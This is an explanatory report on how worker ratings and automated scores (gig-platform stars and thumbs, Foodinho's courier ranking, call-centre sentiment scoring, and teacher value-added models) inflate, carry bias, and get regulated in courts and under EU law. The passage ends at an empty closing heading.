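If clients had become happier, the average client who wrote "good job" would have been happier too, and might have given more stars as a result. The private feedback supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on interpreting text, but it covers only nine months, and about half of the increase in ratings came in 2007.

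Filippas and colleagues explain the drift by what a bad rating costs the person who gives it. In their model, a client who received bad work says so only if

b > c × Δw

Here b is the benefit the client gets from telling the truth, Δw is the pay the worker loses because of the bad rating, and c is the fraction of that loss the client bears, for example through guilt or an angry message. As more clients withhold bad ratings, the same rating also does more harm. Four stars would have raised a typical worker's average when it was 3.74 but would lower it at 4.85, so a client who wants to do no harm then has to give five.

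The formal model leaves out this last step because it has only good and bad ratings. As more clients give good ratings for bad work, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of good work, so the penalty for a bad one shrinks. Suppose half the workers succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent. By the paper's formula, a bad rating costs a worker 19 percent of the value of a successful job if every client is honest, and 13 percent if almost none are. The model therefore predicts that inflation slows down, as it did on the platform.

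In March 2015, the platform began publishing workers' average private scores. It updated each average only after five new scores, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. The private scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written reviews barely changed. Many clients apparently didn't want to damage a worker's prospects. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because the clients were nearly anonymous. The measure got worse because the raters knew it mattered, whereas Goodhart's law usually concerns people who try to raise their own scores.

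Upwork used to include private feedback in the Job Success Score. It has stopped collecting private feedback because freelancers and clients found it confusing, according to Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*. Only public feedback now counts, the kind that clients inflated in the study.

### Racial bias and the change to thumbs

Rating inflation increases the harm that small prejudices do to workers. Where five stars is normal, a customer can reduce a worker's pay by giving him four, even if the customer thinks of four as praise.

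In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied ratings on a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. They had data on 100,759 jobs and 69,971 customer ratings, according to Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*. The platform had replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up or down without announcing the change, so the researchers could compare ratings before and after.

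| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, five-star scale | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Share of ratings with five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Share of ratings with thumbs up, after the change | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Rotman School of Management's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that one platform gave workers with lower average ratings a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs. Under its five-star system, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. Among workers who joined after the platform dropped that system, there was no racial difference in earnings for the same job.

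The rating gap was 1.5 percent of the white workers' average, but the pay gap was 9 percent. Franklin notes that a tenth of a star or less can put a worker in a lower pay bracket. If the ratings account for the whole pay gap, as the researchers argue, the pay rule turned customers' bias into a percentage gap in pay about six times as large as the one in ratings. Making pay depend less steeply on ratings would also have narrowed the pay gap, even with the five-star scale.

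The disappearance of the rating gap doesn't by itself prove that bias caused it, because a coarser scale would also hide a small real difference in quality. Stronger evidence of bias comes from follow-up experiments in which online participants rated equally good work by white and non-white workers. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. Their views affected their ratings less when they could choose only thumbs up or down.

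The researchers think that "how good was it?" is a vague question that leaves room for prejudice, while "was it good or bad?" has a clearer answer. In one experiment, they kept the five stars but told some participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Participants with stronger racial biases then rated non-white workers more favourably than similarly biased participants who didn't get that instruction. The wording may therefore matter as well as the number of options. On the platform, the thumbs question was whether customers would use the worker again.

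A small difference remained after the change. Non-white workers got a thumbs down for 4.6 percent of rated jobs and white workers for 4.1 percent, so non-white workers were about 12 percent more likely to get one. Before the change, they had been 27 percent more likely to get fewer than five stars. The remaining difference of half a percentage point could easily be chance, but it would matter if a platform dismissed people after a few thumbs down.

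No worker could have detected the original racial gap of 0.07 stars from his own ratings. The distribution Filippas and colleagues published for their labour market implies that single ratings vary by about 0.6 stars around the average. If the home-services ratings varied as much, luck would typically move an average of ten ratings by about 0.2 stars, nearly three times the gap. With 500 ratings, luck would move the average by about 0.03 stars, and the gap would remain. A platform can find such a bias by comparing thousands of ratings across groups, and DeCelles recommends regular audits of this kind.

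### What thumbs leave out

According to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, about 85 percent of the platform's customers were already giving five stars, so the researchers argue that the finer scale carried little information. However, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings take many jobs to tell workers apart. Suppose 5 percent of customers would give one worker a thumbs down and 10 percent would give another worker one. After ten rated jobs, the better worker has a 60 percent chance of a perfect record, and the worse one has a 35 percent chance. Thumbs ratings also can't distinguish competent work from outstanding work. This is a minor loss for a platform that only wants to exclude bad workers, but a serious one if it wants to pay the best workers more.

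The researchers suggest asking several specific yes-or-no questions where more detail is needed. DeCelles also suggests letting customers leave detailed comments that don't affect pay.

The study covered one platform and only male workers, and the researchers call for replication. Customer bias probably isn't limited to home repairs. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes evidence from an American restaurant chain that customers may discriminate by both race and gender, but this doesn't show that thumbs ratings would help there. Ratings can also inflate on a simpler scale, and if nearly everyone has a perfect record, a single prejudiced thumbs down stands out more. On eBay, which reports each seller's percentage of positive feedback, the median was 100 percent and the tenth percentile was 98.2 percent, according to research that Filippas and colleagues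 cite.

### Bought praise and threatened ratings

Workers, clients and rivals can all manipulate ratings. Upwork bans trading payment for feedback, withholding payment or work until the other side leaves a good review, and using fake services to raise a score, according to an excerpt of its terms recorded by ConductAtlas (2026). The ban doesn't show how common these practices are. In a survey of clients on the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, 20 percent said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating.

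Both that market and Upwork hide each side's review until the other has submitted one or 14 days have passed. This stops people from retaliating against a bad review with one of their own, but not from making threats or deals beforehand. Uber says it tries to identify customers who abuse ratings or complaints, often to get a refund, and to disregard their allegations when deciding whether to remove a worker.

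A fake review on a gig platform usually requires a transaction, whereas a fake GitHub star requires only an account. Upwork displays a client's feedback only if the client has paid the freelancer at least $1. That minimum is low, so it matters how much each contract counts towards the average rating. If a freelancer with nine five-star ratings and one one-star rating, all from $500 contracts, bought ten five-star reviews through fake $10 contracts, a simple average would rise from 4.6 to 4.8. The market in the inflation study weights ratings by contract value, which would limit the rise to 4.61. An accomplice could use larger contracts and get the money back privately, but each contract would still incur any platform fees.

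Weighting ratings by contract value also gives large clients more power to threaten freelancers. If the freelancer's tenth contract were worth $4,500 instead of $500, it would carry half the total weight, and a one-star rating from that client would lower a perfect 5.0 to 3.0. A rival could use AI to write a convincing review in seconds, but would still have to pay for an expensive job to do the same damage.

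### AI ratings before the work begins

Upwork now also offers ratings that don't come from customers. Clients can require applicants to complete a recorded interview with Uma, Upwork's AI system. The client then sees a rating of "great", "good" or "fair" beside each applicant's name, along with a summary, a transcript and the video, according to Upwork's *Use instant interviews*.

The interview usually takes five to ten minutes, and applicants can't retake it after submitting their proposal. According to Upwork, Uma assesses how well the experience and skills applicants describe match the job. The rating is therefore a prediction based on what applicants say about themselves. It could help newcomers who have no customer ratings yet, but it could also favour people who are good at describing their work.

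Upwork says the interviews focus on skills and experience, not on how applicants look or sound or where they come from. But applicants must answer in English, and Gayed's study of TOEFL essays found that a model's scores could differ by first language even among essays that human raters had placed in the same score band. Upwork could test Uma for a similar problem by comparing its ratings with clients' later judgments of the work, separately for each language group. Those judgments would have their own biases, and Upwork would have them only for applicants whom clients hired.

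## Automated scores that set shifts, pay and dismissal for couriers, drivers and call-centre staff

A customer's rating is often only one part of the score a company uses to manage its workers. Delivery apps combine ratings with their own records of who worked and when, and some call centres use software that scores every conversation without asking the customer for a rating. These scores can affect who gets the best shifts, how large a bonus someone earns and who loses their job. European courts and regulators have investigated several of these systems, so the public knows more about them than companies would normally disclose.

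### How Foodinho ranked its couriers

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. Its couriers book time slots in the app every Monday and Thursday at 4 p.m., and an "excellence score" gave some of them priority. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, describes the score's formula, which inspectors obtained in early 2023.

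The score combined four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 5, over the last 28 days on which the courier had used the app. The weights differed between cities. The table applies the Florence weights to two hypothetical couriers and omits an adjustment that gave recent days more influence.

| Measure | Weight | Courier A | Courier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Customers' ratings | 33% | 3 | 5 |
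| Work during the six busiest hours of the week | 17% | 5 | 0 |
| Turning up for booked slots | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Excellence score | | 3.89 | 2.80 |

Courier B works only weekday lunches and has the best customer ratings in the city, but ranks well below courier A. Two thirds of the score's weight depends on how much a courier works, when, and whether they turn up. A delivery company has good reason to want couriers on Saturday and Sunday evenings, usually the busiest hours, but a courier who looks after children then would score low for reasons unrelated to the quality of their deliveries.

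The score could also reinforce itself. Couriers can deliver only in slots they have booked, so someone who books early can choose the busiest slots, deliver more orders and keep a high score.

Foodinho rescaled each measure according to the range of scores in the city, so the worst courier always got 0, even if every courier was good. If the worst courier had a 4 and the best a 5, their scores became 0 and 5, and all differences became five times as large. A gap of 0.07 points, the size of the racial gap in star ratings on the home-services platform, would have become 0.35. Foodinho then rescaled the total in the same way.

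Couriers could see how many thumbs up and thumbs down they had received, but not which customers or orders these came from. They could object through support, but only in general terms. A courier who didn't know which delivery a complaint was about would find it hard to show that the customer had blamed them for a restaurant's delay.

The penalty for missing a booked slot was fairly mild, because missed slots counted for 5 percent and couriers could cancel until a minute before the start. Deliveroo, a rival, had a harsher system. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

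### The Italian fines of 2021 and 2024

Italy's data protection authority first fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the company had not told couriers that it scored them automatically to decide who could book first. It also lacked adequate ways for couriers to explain their side, contest a decision or get a human to intervene. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The authority accepted that Foodinho's decisions were, but the company still had to provide those safeguards.

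The authority also ordered Foodinho to check regularly whether its algorithms' results were accurate and fair, and to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback. Foodinho had to reassess its use of feedback whenever it changed how feedback affected the score.

Foodinho's second fine, in November 2024, was €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, as Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports. Foodinho had again broken the rule on human intervention in automated decisions, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. The app had also tracked couriers' locations while it was closed, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* describes.

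The second investigation began after a courier died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. An employee disabled the courier's account so that nobody else could use it, and the system automatically sent the courier a deactivation message. Foodinho called this an error and said it had no standard message for such a case.

Foodinho argued that people meaningfully supervised the excellence score, partly because staff often raised the number of couriers allowed in a slot. Raising that number gives more couriers work but doesn't correct anyone's score. During an inspection in July 2023, the company's representatives could not at first explain a value called "rating" that the app was receiving. They later said it was an unused leftover from an old version and had been 4.5 for every courier since 2021. The value may be harmless, but a courier who asked about it would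 probably not have got a useful answer.

A company can break these rules even if its scores are accurate, so the fines alone don't show that Foodinho ranked couriers wrongly. There is better evidence of error in its identity checks. The app sometimes asked couriers to take a selfie, and if a bug closed the app, that counted as a failed check. Foodinho admitted that this could block couriers without justification, and suspended the checks for a while.

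In 2022, Foodinho blocked 53,861 accounts and deactivated 6,369, while about 36,500 couriers made at least one delivery. It could block an account for expired documents or too much undeposited cash, but said it did not block or deactivate anyone in Italy for a bad rating. Before a deactivation, the courier had six days to reply to an accusation but could not work in the meantime, so someone who had done nothing wrong could lose several days' income even if the review worked properly.

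### How software scores a phone call

Software typically scores a call in three steps. Speech recognition first turns the recording into text and separates the agent's words from the customer's. Sentiment analysis then classifies parts of the conversation as positive, neutral or negative, based on the words and sometimes also on vocal features such as pitch and pace. Finally, the software combines these results with other checks, such as whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity, into a quality score. A language model can do this last step by answering questions about the transcript.

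Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, studied call-scoring software in British telecoms and finance call centres. Their November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers found that 81.3 percent of agents in the two sectors were constantly voice-recorded. Pannini and Benassi write that this typically includes sentiment analysis, but the share of agents whose pay depends on the results could be much smaller.

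The evidence about pay comes from interviews with union representatives at eight call centres, who said that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of an employee's pay by up to 40 percent. For an agent with £2,000 a month in basic pay and £300 in variable pay, a 40 percent cut in the variable part would be £120, or about 5 percent of the total. The 40 percent figure is a maximum reported by one side in pay negotiations, so the typical effect may be much smaller.

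Some workers reported that their scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Many of the representatives suspected the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse staff. Developers and managers usually replied that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation. We can't tell from the interviews who is right. But accents could matter even if the developers are right, because the software has to recognise words before it can analyse their meaning.

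### What a wrong transcript can cost

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers than others. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. They measured the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was about as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar don't explain it.

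Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, and the study did not test British accents, so its error rates are a poor guide to a British call centre in 2026. However, the gap between groups may not have closed, even though overall error rates have fallen.

A single wrongly transcribed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an agent says "that's no problem" and the transcript has "that's a problem", the software may count a friendly remark as negative. If the software fails to recognise a required warning that the agent did read out, it may wrongly record a breach of the rules.

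Suppose a quality score gives 20 points for each of five required statements, and two agents make all five on every call. The software misses 3 percent of the first agent's statements and 10 percent of the second's, because it is less accurate with the second agent's accent. Their average scores are 97 and 90. If the bonus requires an average of 95, only the first agent gets it, although both did the job equally well.

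In this example, the second agent loses points on 41 percent of calls, compared with 14 percent for the first. Challenging each of those calls would take the second agent a lot of time, and the agent might not know that transcription was the cause.

To measure how transcription errors affect call-centre agents' scores, an employer could have people correct the transcripts of a random sample of calls, then run the scoring software on both versions and compare the results. The sample should include agents and customers with different accents, because agents could lose points when the software mistranscribes either speaker.

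### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A company can avoid this restriction by involving a person, so courts have to decide how much that person must do. This was a central question when UK drivers sued Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, in the Netherlands.

Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said that software used dozens of rules to look for suspicious activity, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that both employees had to agree, and that the first court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

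On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who had assisted the drivers. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, nobody had heard the drivers' side. Uber also gave no examples of the risk team contacting a driver after a temporary block and deciding the case based on that conversation. In a reply quoted by TaxiPoint, Uber maintained that humans had reviewed the decisions and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

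The three linked rulings concerned deactivation and other automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting fares, and calculating ratings and fraud scores, as Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*. Drivers had also asked Ola about an "earning profile" it kept on them.

Uber and Ola had to tell drivers which factors went into a decision and roughly how much weight each had. According to a commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that secrecy did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023, it found that Uber had not complied with one of the rulings and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound,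 *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

An explanation of Foodinho's score might consist of the four measures and their weights. A courier in Florence would then know that working on weekend evenings counts for 17 percent of the score, but would need information about the delivery to judge whether a particular thumbs down was fair.

The Dutch court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a genuine human reviewer may no longer owe the worker an explanation of the algorithm. But workers would still need that explanation to tell the reviewer what went wrong.

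In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022. The system temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

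Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The authority based the size of the fine on Uber's worldwide business, so it does not measure drivers' losses.

WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes another case, which challenges Uber's automated pay and ride allocation. The foundation's preliminary estimate is that 48 percent of drivers in a Dutch data set earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. That average excludes the other 52 percent, who by the same estimate did not lose money, so it doesn't show how the system affected the average driver.

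### What EU law requires

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives people who work through apps more specific rights:

- *Explanation:* platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them, including how these judge their performance.
- *Human review:* workers can ask a person to review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).
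- *Dismissal:* only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.

Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems. Haász (2026) notes in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. That ban would be relevant to sentiment analysis of an app worker's voice, but it does not protect ordinary call-centre employees, who don't work through a platform.

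The directive is strictest about suspension and dismissal. A system like Foodinho's could still rank couriers automatically, as long as the couriers got an explanation and could ask for a review. But a courier at the bottom of the ranking might find only quiet slots left and lose much of their income without being suspended.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only four of the 27, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, did so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans by then, and a few, including Sweden, already met parts of the directive. Roughly 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them will have to wait for the new national rules, though the GDPR already applies to them.

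The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will also require human oversight when employers use algorithms to manage workers. According to Pannini and Benassi, this duty applies from December 2027. It extends beyond platforms, so it matters for call centres in the EU. The UK is outside the EU and has no AI-specific law, so the call centres in their survey don't have to follow either set of rules for their British staff.

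### Can human review correct the scores?

Employers have good reasons to automate scoring. Supervisors used to judge a call-centre agent by listening to a small sample of calls. If call quality varies by about 15 points from one call to the next, the average of five calls will typically be about 7 points too high or too low by chance, while the average of 500 calls will typically be off by less than 1 point. Software can also apply the same rules to everyone, whereas a supervisor might choose a friend's best calls. With every call on record, a company can more easily identify recurring problems and the training people need.

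But as with repeated marking of exam answers, scoring more calls doesn't remove a mistake the software keeps making. The agent with the less familiar accent would still be about 7 points behind after 500 calls. A supervisor who understood the accent might not make that mistake.

The most direct evidence on how often review corrects mistakes comes from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. This suggests that mistaken deactivations are common and that review can reverse many of them. The survey may overstate the share of mistakes, because people who never got their accounts back are less likely to still be platform workers. It may also understate that share, because some workers who were never cleared may have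 been innocent people whose appeals failed.

The call-centre research offers weaker support. In some workplaces, agents could ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others this was difficult. Agents felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct them. This is evidence of whether people think the process is fair, which matters for morale, but it does not show how many scores managers corrected or whether the corrections were right.

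How the review works probably matters more than whether a company has one. A manager who listens to the recording can catch a mistake by the software that a manager who reads the faulty transcript is likely to repeat. Under European guidance on the GDPR, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Pannini and Benassi, many call-centre managers seem to have only a limited understanding of the algorithms, so giving them authority may not be enough.

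Human review of scores can bring back some of the favouritism that automation was supposed to remove, since a manager could raise a friend's score and reject everyone else's complaints. Employers can limit this by recording every change with a reason and having a second person check a sample. This would still take much less work than listening to every call, especially if reviewers concentrated on scores that could lead to a lost bonus or dismissal.

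Companies may also worry that workers will game a score once they know how it works. The risk depends on what the score measures. A courier who learns the Florence weights and works more weekend evenings is doing what Foodinho wants, but a call-centre agent who learns that the software counts cheerful words can add them to every sentence without helping anyone. Secrecy would make gaming harder, but it would also stop honest workers from finding mistakes in their scores.

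Workers may also change their behaviour because they fear a score they don't understand. In research across a dozen countries, drivers told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

Appeals don't reveal every error, because workers challenge only the scores they notice and have time to dispute. Employers should also review a random sample of unchallenged scores, including high ones. If reviewers change far more scores for speakers with one accent than for others, the software needs fixing, and the employer can pay the bonuses it wrongly withheld.

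## Teacher value-added scores: a long trial of paying and dismissing by estimated contribution

Most of the scoring systems described so far are too new or too secret for anyone to know how well they work over many years. Teacher scores are the main exception. American school districts have tied pay and jobs to them for well over a decade, and economists have followed some of the pupils into adulthood. Statistical models rather than AI produced the scores, but they also had to estimate one person's contribution to a result that families, other teachers and the pupils influenced.

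### Comparing pupils with their predicted scores

A pupil's test score depends heavily on what the child knew before the school year began, so ranking teachers by average scores would favour those who start with the strongest pupils. A value-added model tries to remove that advantage. In simple form:

this year's score = a + b × last year's score + c × background + teacher's effect + everything else

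A program finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the results of thousands of pupils. Background can include family income, disability or how well the pupil knows English. A teacher's value-added is the average difference between the pupils' actual scores and the scores the model predicts they would get with an average teacher.

Suppose the predicted score is 22 plus 0.7 times last year's score, minus 4 points if the family has a low income. A very small class might look like this:

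| Pupil | Last year's score | Low income | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Yes | 46 | 55 | +9 |
| 2 | 50 | No | 57 | 54 | −3 |
| 3 | 60 | Yes | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| 4 | 70 | No | 71 | 69 | −2 |
| 5 | 80 | No | 78 | 83 | +5 |

The differences average +3, so the teacher's value-added is 3 points. Dropping only the income adjustment from the formula would lower it to 1.4 points. The choice of background facts therefore affects which teachers score well.

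A value-added score is meant to estimate how much better or worse a teacher's students did than they would have done with an average teacher, rather than with no teacher. Because zero means average, roughly half of all teachers will always score below zero, even if every teacher in the country improves.

### How often the scores misclassify teachers

If pupil 1 had been ill on the day of the test and scored 40 instead of 55, the teacher's value-added score would have dropped from 3 points to zero. In a class of 25, the same drop in one pupil's score would have lowered it by only 0.6 points, but a normal class is still small enough for luck to matter a lot.

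In a 2009 study of Florida teachers, Daniel McCaffrey and colleagues found that teachers' scores in consecutive years correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. Some of the year-to-year change may be real, since teachers have better and worse years. But if the correlation is 0.35 and scores follow a bell curve, only about 36 percent of the teachers in the bottom fifth will be there again the next year, and about 30 percent will be above average.

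*What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* (Schochet and Chiang, 2013) estimated how often value-added scores would misclassify teachers when a district compares them with the average. The error rate was about 35 percent with one year of data and 25 percent with three. With three years of data, one in four truly average teachers would look worse than average, and one in four teachers who were truly worse than average by about three months of learning in mathematics would not be identified. Error rates across all teachers, including those far from the dividing line, were lower, at about 20 percent with one year of data and 10 percent with three.

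The drop from 35 to 25 percent is almost exactly what random errors would produce, because tripling the data divides random error by the square root of three. By the same arithmetic, it would take about ten years of data to reach 11 percent and 18 years to reach 5 percent. Many teachers don't stay that long, and a district that waited would leave weak teachers in place.

A district can avoid dismissing average teachers by acting only on extreme scores, but then it misses more of the weak ones. Houston divided each teacher's value-added by its standard error, which measures how much the score might be off by luck. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories, according to the United States District Court, Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). If the standard errors were right, luck alone would put only about 2 percent of average teachers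 there. But at the precision implied by the one-year error rate, the cutoff would catch only about 11 percent of teachers who were three months of learning worse than average, or about 25 percent with three years of data.

Including more pupils in a teacher's score reduces the effect of one child's illness or lucky guesses. For a problem that affects the whole class, such as building work outside the window on test day, more years of data help but more pupils don't. Neither helps if the same problem recurs every year. A teacher whose principal always gives her the most disruptive pupils will reliably get a low score. A specialist who tutors the same pupils can raise the class teacher's score, so the teacher gets credit for the specialist's work. A history teacher may have no score if the state tests only reading and mathematics.

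### The dispute over who teaches whom

In 2010, the economist Jesse Rothstein published a simple test for unfair comparisons. A fifth-grade teacher can't have affected how much pupils learned in fourth grade. But when Rothstein ran common value-added models on North Carolina data, fifth-grade teachers appeared to have substantial effects on their pupils' fourth-grade progress.

This happens because schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random. A principal might put children who had an unusually bad year with a patient teacher. Some of those children were just unlucky on the last test and would do better on the next one with any teacher, but the patient teacher would get the credit. Rothstein's test showed that such sorting exists and that simple models don't correct for it. It did not show how much sorting distorts a good model's scores, since controlling for earlier test results removes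 part of the problem.

In 2014, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff tried to measure the remaining distortion by studying what happened when teachers moved, using records of more than a million children in New York City. If the scores are accurate, then when an average fifth-grade teacher replaces one with a high score, the school's fifth-grade results should fall by about as much as the two scores predict. If the departing teacher's score had merely reflected good pupils, the results should hardly change, because the school still has the same kind of pupils. The results changed almost exactly as the scores predicted.

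The economists also linked the pupils to tax records. Pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one for a year would raise the class's combined lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or about $9,000 per pupil in a class of 28. These results are much stronger evidence of validity than agreement with somebody's opinion, which is the usual test for the systems in earlier sections.

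Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated both analyses in North Carolina and got similar results, but found that staff changes coincided with changes in pupils' preparation. If a school's incoming fifth-graders are already stronger in the year a better teacher arrives, their good results can't all be due to the teacher. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance of the bias was 10 to 35 percent as large as the variance of teachers' true effects. He also found that the results for adult outcomes depended on which background facts the model included.

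Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied that Rothstein's way of filling in missing data created bias, that his test would reject even valid research designs, and that his adjustments gave unreliable estimates of long-term effects. One of their examples involves teachers who follow pupils from one grade to the next. Suppose an excellent teacher taught fifth grade in 1994 and then left. She may also have taught that year's fifth-graders when they were in fourth grade, but she can't have taught the 1995 fifth-graders, who were in fourth grade while she was teaching fifth. The 1995 group's earlier scores could then be lower because they never had her, even if they were equally able pupils.

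The exchange did not settle how large the bias is, but both sides' results support the view that value-added scores contain real information about teaching. The disagreement matters more for individual teachers than for policy averages, because the New York test examined whether predictions are right on average. Predictions could be right on average even if the model overrated teachers of one kind of class and underrated teachers of another.

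Even on Rothstein's estimate, bias affects a single year's score less than luck does. A year-to-year correlation of 0.35 implies that the variance due to luck is nearly twice the variance due to stable differences between teachers, and so at least five times the variance due to bias. In a ten-year average, luck and bias would contribute similar amounts of variance.

The New York results also come from a period when the scores had little or no effect on teachers' careers, so they can't show whether the scores would stay as informative once jobs depended on them.

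### Washington's bonuses and dismissals

Washington DC's public school district, DCPS, introduced its evaluation system, IMPACT, in 2009. Teachers can lose their jobs for low ratings, and those rated "highly effective" can earn bonuses of up to $25,000. According to DCPS's *IMPACT*, a rating combines classroom observations, pupils' achievement, a pupil survey and the teacher's contribution to the school. Value-added originally made up half the rating for teachers who had a value-added score. According to DCPS's *IMPACT Plus*, the district cut that share to 35 percent after teachers complained, although it still considered value-added the fairest and most accurate measure of a teacher's effect on achievement.

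Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff studied the early years of IMPACT by comparing teachers whose ratings fell just above and just below a cutoff. These teachers were nearly identical, but those just below the cutoff faced dismissal if they did not improve within a year. The threat raised the share who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed raised their ratings by 0.27 standard deviations. The chance of a large permanent raise improved the ratings of teachers near the top by 0.24 standard deviations.

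These results are good evidence that the stakes changed behaviour, but weaker evidence that teaching improved, because the outcome was the IMPACT rating itself, which a teacher might raise by learning what observers look for. In a 2017 study, Melinda Adnot, Dee, Veronica Katz and Wyckoff measured pupils' achievement instead. When low-rated teachers left, achievement in their grades rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. The ratings had apparently identified teachers whom the district could replace with better ones. But most teachers in Washington had no individual value-added score, so the two studies mainly support a system that combines several measures and usually gives observation the most weight.

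In December 2013, the district disclosed that a programming mistake by its contractor, Mathematica, had given 44 teachers, about a tenth of those with value-added scores, the wrong rating for the previous school year. Half the ratings were too high and half too low, and one teacher had already lost their job because of the mistake. Preventing this kind of error required someone to check the program, because more data would not have helped.

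### Cheating on the tests

The simplest way to raise a value-added score is to change pupils' answers on the test. In a 2003 study, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for this in Chicago's schools by searching for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating increased when the stakes rose.

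In 2011, state investigators reported finding cheating at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined, and named 178 teachers and principals. Atlanta schools had to meet targets for test results. These targets weren't value-added scores, but both give staff a reason to change students' answers.

Value-added makes this kind of cheating particularly harmful to colleagues. In the five-pupil example, if somebody had added 10 points to every pupil's score last year, this year's predictions would rise by 7 points, and the new teacher's value-added would fall from +3 to −4 even though she taught just as well.

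Sarah Wysocki, a Washington teacher who lost her job in 2011 despite good classroom observations, believed that cheating on her pupils' earlier tests had lowered her value-added score. Many of the pupils had come from a school with an unusually high number of erased and corrected answers, and some read far below the level of their earlier scores. Nobody proved that cheating caused her low score, and the district did not reverse its decision.

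### IMPACT in 2026

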